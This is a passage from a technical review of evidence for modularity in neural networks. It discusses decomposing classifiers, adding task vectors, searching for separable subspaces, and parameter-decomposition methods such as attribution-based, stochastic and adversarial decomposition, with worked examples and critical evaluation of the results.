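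These exchanges resemble the half of Wimsatt's first test that involves swapping parts for equivalent ones. Here, the hypothesis determines which parts count as equivalent. Unlike relabelling units, these exchanges can fail the test, because they change the activations but leave the connections in place.

However, a hypothesis that puts every input in its own group cannot fail, because no exchange is possible. This is the same problem as treating every input as a separate context, and the solution is similarly to prefer hypotheses that pass with large groups. Passing also doesn't show that the description is useful. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes detailed explanations of part of a network from rough descriptions of the whole, such as a division into modules. It argues that causal scrubbing mainly tests the detailed kind and offers little guidance on what makes a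 rough description good beyond reproducing the network's outputs.

### Dividing a classifier and recombining the pieces

Lee and colleagues come closest to Wimsatt's test of decomposition and reaggregation. They define *decompositionality* as a property of a trained classifier, which has it if smaller components can together reproduce its decisions. With components m₁ to m_K and a rule A that combines their answers, the divided classifier is

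F↓(x) = A(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_K(x))

The division has to meet three conditions, with these thresholds in their experiments:

- On inputs near a decision boundary, F↓ disagrees with the original network at most 10 per cent of the time.
- For any two components, the units they share make up at most 50 per cent of all the units that either one uses.
- Each component leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original network.

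The first condition prevents the components from changing what the network does. The other two rule out a trivial division into several copies of the whole network.

Lee and colleagues find inputs near a boundary using the *margin*, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. If the scores are 5.1 for "cat", 5.0 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 0.1, and a small change to the image could switch the answer to "dog". They test the divided classifier on the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins.

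The divided classifier has one component per class. Each component starts as the complete network, and a learned mask then removes half of its units without changing the remaining weights. The training data for the masks includes artificial inputs close to a boundary between classes. Each is made by altering an input until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between the two versions. The classifier chooses the class whose component gives it the highest score.

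They tested this on BERT-small, a language model, using the text datasets DBPedia-14 (14 classes) and AG News (four classes). They also compared their masks with simpler ways of choosing what to remove. Wanda ranks weights by their size and the activity they receive, and MI pruning ranks units by how much information their activity carries about the class.

| Texts and method | Disagreement near boundaries (%) | Largest overlap (%) | All conditions met? |
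|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, learned masks | 5.2 | 36.3 | Yes |
| AG News, learned masks | 21.3 | 39.5 | No |
| DBPedia-14, learned masks that start by favouring large weights | 12.7 | 92.2 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 1.0 | 99.4 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on units | 38.0 | 98.9 | No |
| DBPedia-14, MI pruning on units | 34.9 | 86.7 | No |

Applied to single weights, Wanda preserved the network's decisions almost perfectly, but by keeping nearly the same weights for every class. This shows why the conditions on size and overlap are necessary. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration because their components either disagreed too often with the original network or overlapped too much.

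Lee and colleagues conclude that architecture determines whether a network is decomposable, with language models storing class information in separate parts and image classifiers spreading it out. The evidence for this is thin, because the only success was on one of the two language tasks, and the same architecture failed on the other. They acknowledge that the two sets of texts differ in several ways besides the number of classes.

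The threshold for overlap is also lenient. Two components that each kept a random half of the units would share a quarter of all units and use three-quarters between them, so their overlap would be about 33 per cent. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 was 36 per cent, which is no lower than expected by chance. The components differ, but their overlap is not evidence that each class has its own units.

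Not all the components work alone. The best one disagreed with the original on 1.7 per cent of inputs near its boundary, but the worst disagreed on 50.7 per cent. The combined classifier still succeeded because other components could outvote a poor one. Each of the 14 components keeps half of the units, so together they contain about seven times as many units as the original network. Wimsatt's test reassembles the system using each part once, so this experiment is only a loose match.

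### Adding changes from separate fine-tunings

A different kind of recombination uses *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing network on a narrower task. Subtracting the original weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned ones gives the change τ that the task produced. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight image-classification tasks, added the changes from several of them, and used the result as a single network:

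new weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The scaling factor λ was chosen by testing values on held-out data. With two tasks, the combined network did nearly as well as two separate networks, but it lost more accuracy as more tasks were added.

Adding together the weight changes from two tasks does not always add their effects. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by two weights in turn, both initially 1. Training on one task changes the first weight to 1.2, which raises the output by 0.2*x*. Training on another changes the second weight to 1.5, which raises the output by 0.5*x*. Together, the changes give an output of 1.2 × 1.5 × *x* = 1.8*x*, a rise of 0.8*x* instead of 0.7*x*. The extra 0.1*x* comes from the interaction between the changes, and such interactions can accumulate in a large network. Two tasks may also push the same weight in opposite directions, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues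 identified in 2023 as one reason combined networks lose accuracy.

When adding the weight changes for two tasks works, each change has little effect on how the network handles the other task's inputs. This is evidence that the changes are nearly independent, but it doesn't show that the original network had a module for each task, since both changes may alter many of the same weights in compatible ways. It also helps that the changes start from the same network. Averaging the weights of two layers within a network is a different operation, and Garcia found that it can fail badly even when the layers pass his swapping tests.

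### Tolerance and the choice of property

None of these networks passes exactly, so whether one passes depends on how much change we allow. Garcia measured replacement for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium. At a threshold of 0.05, 18 pairs count as interchangeable, and at 0.10, 98 do. His figures for the best pair also conflict. He gives 0.036 as the divergence in the worse direction and 0.001 as the average of both directions. Divergences cannot be negative, so the average would have to be at least 0.018, and the two figures cannot both describe the same quantity.

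The choice of system property matters as much as the threshold. The divided classifier for AG News failed because it disagreed with the original on 21 per cent of the inputs near a boundary, which make up only a fifth of all inputs. If it agreed everywhere else, it would disagree on about 4 per cent of all inputs, and would pass if the property were ordinary accuracy with the same tolerance of 10 per cent.

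TabPFN-3 shows the same effect for late layers. Gong and colleagues found that 72 per cent of its predictions had settled on their final class by the tenth of 24 layers. The later layers raised accuracy considerably more on inputs that lay close to more than one class. Whether an experimenter concludes that the later layers are dispensable could therefore depend on whether the test inputs are mostly easy or ambiguous.

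A baseline from the same network is more informative than a fixed threshold. Lad and colleagues compared each swap with a deletion in the same place, which separates the effect of moving a layer from the effect of losing it. Random halves of the units could be the baseline for learned masks. If the random halves reproduced the network's decisions as well as the masks did, the division by class would show redundancy rather than specialised parts.

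## Evidence from learned parts: subspaces and parameter components

Most of the experiments so far took their candidate parts from the network's design: units, single weights, experts, attention heads or layers. They could therefore miss modules that do not correspond to any of these. An algorithm can instead search for the parts, either among the directions in a layer's activity or the ways of writing the weights as a sum.

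### Two signals in two units

A layer of two units is enough to show why units may be the wrong parts. Suppose it carries two signals, *a* and *b*, which the network uses for different tasks, and the activations are

h₁ = 0.8*a* − 0.6*b* and h₂ = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

This rotates the point (*a*, *b*) by about 37 degrees. Later layers can recover the signals by rotating back, with *a* = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and *b* = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. When *a* = 5 and *b* = 10, the activations are −2 and 11, and ablation has these effects:

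| Removed | Recovered *a* | Recovered *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |
| Unit 1 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Unit 2 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| The direction (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 10 |
| The direction (−0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 |

Removing either unit corrupts both signals, while removing either direction deletes one signal and leaves the other exactly as it was.

The two signals' directions need not be at right angles. If h₁ = *a* + 0.6*b* and h₂ = 0.8*b*, later layers can still recover both signals, but *a* moves the activity along (1, 0) and *b* moves it along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are about 53 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each signal its own coordinate. A non-orthogonal invertible matrix can, but it stretches some directions more than others. The ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest is its *condition number*, which is 1 for a rotation and grows as the two signals' directions get closer together.

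### Searching for subspaces

Saha and colleagues search for the matrix Q described earlier, which splits a layer's activity into a block z_A for one function, a block z_B for the other and a remainder. When Q can be any invertible matrix, they limit its condition number. When Q may only reorder the units, gradient-based training cannot search over the orderings directly because they are discrete. Saha and colleagues instead train a matrix of positive numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then round it to the nearest reordering.

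For recurrent networks, they train Q together with two simple linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

loss(f_A(z_A), y_A) + loss(f_B(z_B), y_B) + a penalty that depends on the kind of matrix

where y_A and y_B are the correct outputs for the two tasks. This rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It does not penalise a block for also helping with the other task, so a search can succeed by this standard and still fail the ablation test.

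Image classifiers and language models have no pair of separate tasks to train on, so Saha and colleagues use pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For content, they pair two versions of the same scene in different artistic styles. For style, they pair two scenes in the same style. The loss for each block is the average of

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the block's activity on an input and on that input's partner, each s⁻ is the same measure for the input and a different input, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the block's activity on an input is more similar to its activity on the partner than to its activity on other inputs.

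### What ablation shows

The recurrent networks provide the causal evidence. For two tasks, let S₁ and S₂ be the loss of accuracy on each task after removing its own block, and C₁ and C₂ the loss on each after removing the other task's block. The index of double dissociation is

max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

It is positive only if the smaller of the two intended effects exceeds the larger of the two side effects.

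In one experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. They were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion to 50.8 per cent and on colour to 83.6. Removing the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8 per cent and on motion to 84.6. With these averages, the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. It can hardly exceed 0.37, because each question has only two answers and a network that guesses is still right half the time. Only general invertible matrices produced an index this high. Groups of units and rotated subspaces scored close to zero at every size tested, from 2 to 50 of the layer's 256 dimensions.

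In the main experiment, mentioned earlier, Saha and colleagues try to separate responding in the opposite direction from comparing two stimuli. The networks use one of two activation functions, tanh, which levels off, or softplus, which keeps rising. To assign units to tasks, they calculate (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B) for each unit, where V_A and V_B are the variances of its activity during the two tasks. They count a unit as specialised if this value is above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this measure, 74 per cent of units are specialised in softplus networks and 30 per cent in tanh networks.

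| Parts removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units chosen by the best reordering found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks have no useful division by units but a clear one by subspaces. Their score of 0.00 means that the side effects of removing units were at least as large as the weaker of the two intended effects, not that removing units did nothing.

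The values for subspaces at any angle, 0.47 and 0.70, are somewhat inflated because they are the best that Saha and colleagues found over all the subspace sizes and condition number limits they tried. But the search also misses good solutions. Every rotation is an invertible matrix, so the last row should never be lower than the one above it, yet in softplus networks it is. A high index on new trials is therefore good evidence of separable subspaces, but a low one may only mean that the search was poor.

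Tasks that share a computation did not separate into different parts of the network. When Saha and colleagues paired the comparison task with a version that adds a delay, the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. The index was about as low when they paired the comparison task with a version in which the network also had to ignore a second kind of stimulus. These results fit the criterion of differential contribution, which gives little reason to expect separate parts for tasks that need mostly the same computation.

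### What retrieval shows

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because Saha and colleagues tested which inputs look alike within each subspace, rather than removing the subspaces and measuring what the models could no longer do.

The image test used 10,000 images, made by combining 100 photographs with 100 artistic styles, so each image shares its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. Both ratios are based on each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the share with the same content in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In the sentence test, each subspace was used to pick out a paraphrase from 70 sentences with the same grammar,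 or a sentence with the same grammar from 70 paraphrases. A score of 0 means that both subspaces did equally well, and a score of 1 means that only the intended one succeeded. The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image classifier, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Allowed matrices | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorderings | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
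| Rotations | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible matrices | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other image classifiers showed the same progression, but the ResNets did not. ResNet-50 had ratios of only about 1.17, even with invertible matrices. In the language experiment, paraphrases often share words, so part of the meaning score may reflect vocabulary.

Retrieval shows what information a subspace contains, but not whether the network uses it. In each of the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each direction accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in its signal, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The content and style subspaces might be equally dispensable. Saha and colleagues propose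 testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

Stretching is another reason for caution. Some of the matrices for images had condition numbers around 10,000, which can enlarge tiny differences in activity until they determine which images are neighbours, even if the rest of the network barely responds to those differences. Saha and colleagues found good separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme stretching does not explain the whole effect, but ablation would be a more direct test.

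### Would the search find modules in any network?

A matrix for 256 dimensions has 65,536 entries to adjust. A search with that much freedom might produce "modules" in a network that has none, and Saha and colleagues ran several controls to rule this out:

- For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they tried 100 random matrices with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned matrices.
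- They repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers, and the average index was 0.010.
- They shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, and the retrieval measures fell to about chance.
- They tried to separate the content of images of handwritten digits from the digit's category. This should fail, since the exact content determines the category, and it did.

The controls show that the search does not find a separation for arbitrary labels or for functions that overlap. None of them uses an untrained network, so they do not show how much of the separation comes from training.

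This matters most for the retrieval results. An untrained network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input, including colours, textures and outlines. If an invertible matrix could separate content from style in such a network, or in the pixels, the Swin-Base result would be evidence more about images than about the effects of training. Shuffling the labels does not test this possibility, because it destroys the real difference between content and style.

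An untrained network is less useful as a control for the ablation results because it cannot do the tasks. Removing a subspace cannot lower its accuracy, so the index would be about zero whatever the network's structure. A recurrent network with random internal connections and trained outputs would be a better control. If its subspaces dissociated the tasks just as well, training the internal connections would not explain the separation.

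### Splitting the weights into a sum

The search for subspaces starts with two functions that a researcher has chosen. *Parameter decomposition* is more ambitious because it looks for all of a network's parts without requiring a researcher to specify their functions first. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for parameter components that together sum to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be necessary for any one input.

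A network with a single weight matrix shows why all three are necessary. Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). It turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the input (0, 1) into (0, 3). Suppose that at most one of the two input numbers is nonzero at a time. Simplicity here means low *rank*, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output.

| Components | Sum to W? | Needed for each input | Highest rank |
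|---|---|---|---|
| [2 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 3] | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| [1 0; 0 1.5], twice | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| W itself | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| [2 5; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 3] | No | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the natural answer, with one part for each input number. Every other row breaks at least one requirement. The components in the last row give the right output on every input in the data, but the 5 is unrelated to the real network.

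The parts the method finds also depend on the set of inputs used. If both input numbers were always nonzero, every input would require both components in the first row, and the method would not favor them over W itself.

Braun and colleagues turn the requirements into three losses and train the components P₁ to P_C to minimise them:

- Faithfulness: the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum P₁ + … + P_C.
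- Minimality: the difference between the network's output on an input and the output when only the *k* most important components are present.
- Simplicity: the sum of |λ|^*p* over the *k* components in use, where the λ are the *singular values* of their matrices, a measure of how far a matrix stretches each independent direction, and *p* is between 0 and 1.

Because *p* is less than 1, the last loss favours matrices that concentrate their effect in few directions. With *p* = ½, a matrix with one singular value of 2 has a loss of √2 ≈ 1.41, while a matrix with two singular values of 1 has a loss of 2.

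The difficult step is deciding which components are most important for an input. Testing every combination of C components would take 2^C runs of the network, so the method estimates each component's importance from how steeply the output changes as the weights change. These estimates can be badly wrong. For example, if the output of part of the network is at its maximum, a small change to that part's input has no effect, but removing the input might have a large one.

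Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose correct decomposition they knew. The first reconstructs its inputs from a smaller number of hidden dimensions, and the method found one component for each input. The second computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the method found one component for each function. The third computes functions that span several layers, and the method found components that also span several layers. Neither clustering units nor removing them one at a time could have found these components, because there are fewer units than functions. But the method takes a lot of computation, since each component is as large as the whole network, and Braun and colleagues say its sensitivity to settings is still an unsolved problem.

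### From toy models to language models

Later in 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, which needs less compute and identifies the important components differently. It splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of rank one. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the activity entering the matrix and writes to one direction in the activity leaving it. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has 2,359,296 entries, but each of its subcomponents can be specified with 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Subcomponents that are always needed together can form a larger component.

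The new method also replaces the estimates based on slopes with a second network, which learns to predict the *causal importance* of each subcomponent on each input as a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its *g* and 1, and requires the output to stay about the same. It therefore leaves a subcomponent with *g* = 1 unchanged, but may shrink one with *g* = 0 by any amount or remove it completely.

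Removing the unimportant parts in random combinations is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. If one part adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Removing just one changes the output by 2, so both count as important under the random test. Testing random combinations also deals with redundancy, which the earlier experiments on single parts could miss. If either of two copies is enough, they can't both be classed as unimportant, because some combinations would then remove both.

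Bushnaq and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why the test must be this strict. A useless decomposition could have a separate component for every input, each made to give the right output on that input alone. Treating every input as its own context threatened to make contextualism trivial in the same way. The single-input components fail the stricter test because they interfere with one another when several are present at once.

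Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, still removes unimportant parts at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it. It adds a penalty on subcomponents that matter on many inputs, because some had two unrelated functions. Earlier work had applied stochastic decomposition to one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every weight matrix in a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, except those that convert tokens to and from activity.

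The search had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, were important at each position in a text. With all the subcomponents present, the prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model reached losses in this range after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

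The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for harmful removals. After 20 steps of such a search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, about the same as when two words that were equally likely in the original get probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. The divergence was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so the altered model gives almost no probability to words that were likely in the original. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since an extensive search can exploit faint interference that almost never matters in practice. This is reasonable for someone who plans only a few specific ablations, but it leaves unclear how far these parts can be called "unimportant".

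Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, one responds to the word "it", another to newlines and the ends of texts, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most are spread over several attention heads. One subcomponent helps the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing it greatly reduced this attention, and no other removal of the same kind did. Although this subcomponent has a distinct function, it is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens. In this respect it resembles the sector of the economy that Simon had to treat separately because it interacted with most of the others.

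Editing the model gives a more practical test of how well the parts separate. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Small adjustments trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit, while those trained on ten examples had fewer near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this case because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so it shows that such edits are possible but not that they usually work.

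Adversarial decomposition has since been tested on larger models, with less success. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a competitor, PD Transcoder, and compares the two methods on GPT-2 small and two larger models. On the two larger models, adversarial decomposition's interpretability score was close to chance, even when the comparison ignored subcomponents with low importance. Adding a training signal from inside the network improved that score in all three models but had mixed effects on other measures. Independent tests would be valuable, since this comparison comes from the paper that proposes the rival method. For now, the evidence for interpretable parameter components comes mostly from small models.

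### Grouping contributions instead of activations

CODEC (ICLR 2026) looks for groups of hidden units by their *contributions* to the output instead of their activations. In the four-unit network, when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, unit 1 has an activation of 4 and adds 2 to both outputs, while unit 3 has an activation of 2, adds 1 to output 1 and subtracts 1 from output 2. Both activations are positive, so a method that used only activations would not detect that the units push output 2 in opposite directions. It would also give weight to a very active unit whose outgoing connections are all zero.

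Grouping by contributions therefore comes closer to the criterion of differential contribution. It also avoids the mismatch that Lange and colleagues found between what units respond to and how they affect the output. But a unit's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because later units can compensate for its absence. Researchers therefore still need to ablate the groups found this way to show whether the network depends on them.

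### Different jobs or few connections

None of these methods searches equally for both properties of a module. The index used by Saha and colleagues measures only differential contribution. A subspace can score highly while drawing on every unit in a layer and receiving input from every unit in the layer before. Saha and colleagues note that modules made of units require less wiring, because later circuits need to connect only to the units they use. Subspaces do not reduce wiring in this way, so Saha and colleagues' results do not test the criterion of local relations.

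Parameter decomposition comes a little closer to local relations. A rank-one subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, so it has a narrow interface with the rest of the network. But any number of later subcomponents may read what it writes. The 205 subcomponents that matter at an average position form 20,910 pairs, and if most of those pairs interacted strongly, nobody could understand the parts one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that parts which can be removed in many combinations cannot interact much. A preliminary analysis of their model supports this, though they do not consider it conclusive.

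The way the method decides which parts matter also gives a reason for doubt. The second network predicts causal importance from the activity of all the layers at once. If it needs all of that input, then describing when a part matters requires information from the whole network, which counts against local relations. A few nearby signals might be enough to predict each part's importance, and an experiment could test this by restricting the predictor's input.

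As for differential contribution, requiring few components per input encourages parts that are needed for different inputs, but those parts need not have different effects. Two subcomponents could do the same arithmetic for different inputs, like the duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found. The complexity penalty doesn't prevent this either, because each copy can be simple on its own.

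### Do different runs find the same parts?

If a network has one correct set of parts, repeated searches with different random starting points should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same language model five times and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. They measured closeness by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

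| What they compared | Average similarity of closest matches | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions written | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Directions read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | – |

The runs agree far more than chance would predict, but a similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, so a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run. This average could mean that all the parts match loosely, or that about a quarter match almost perfectly and the rest not at all. In the second case, researchers could keep the parts that recur and treat the others as artifacts of the search.

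*Transcoders*, which imitate a layer with a second network that uses a few features at a time, were more repeatable when trained in the usual way, with an average similarity of 0.81 for one type and 0.61 for another. When trained to reproduce the model's final output, as adversarial decomposition is, they scored only 0.44 and 0.35. Repeatability therefore depends heavily on the training goal. It doesn't prove correctness, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Transcoders also split broad features into narrower ones when more features were available. In a small transcoder, 57 per cent of the features had more than one match in a larger one. For adversarial decomposition, the figure was 2.7 per cent, and the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available grew eightfold. The method seems to find roughly the same number of parts each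 time, but not consistently the same ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one, as with the two divisions of the four-unit network. Two such decompositions can still lead to the same predictions about anything that can be checked, such as how a particular ablation changes the outputs. A useful comparison between runs would therefore also test whether their decompositions lead to the same predictions.

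The same question arises for subspaces. Saha and colleagues found similar dissociations in ten separately trained networks, and the index varied little between networks at a subspace size of 15. This shows that training regularly produces separable subspaces for motion and colour. To test whether the subspaces themselves are unique, researchers would need to repeat the search within one network from different starting points and measure the angles between the resulting subspaces.
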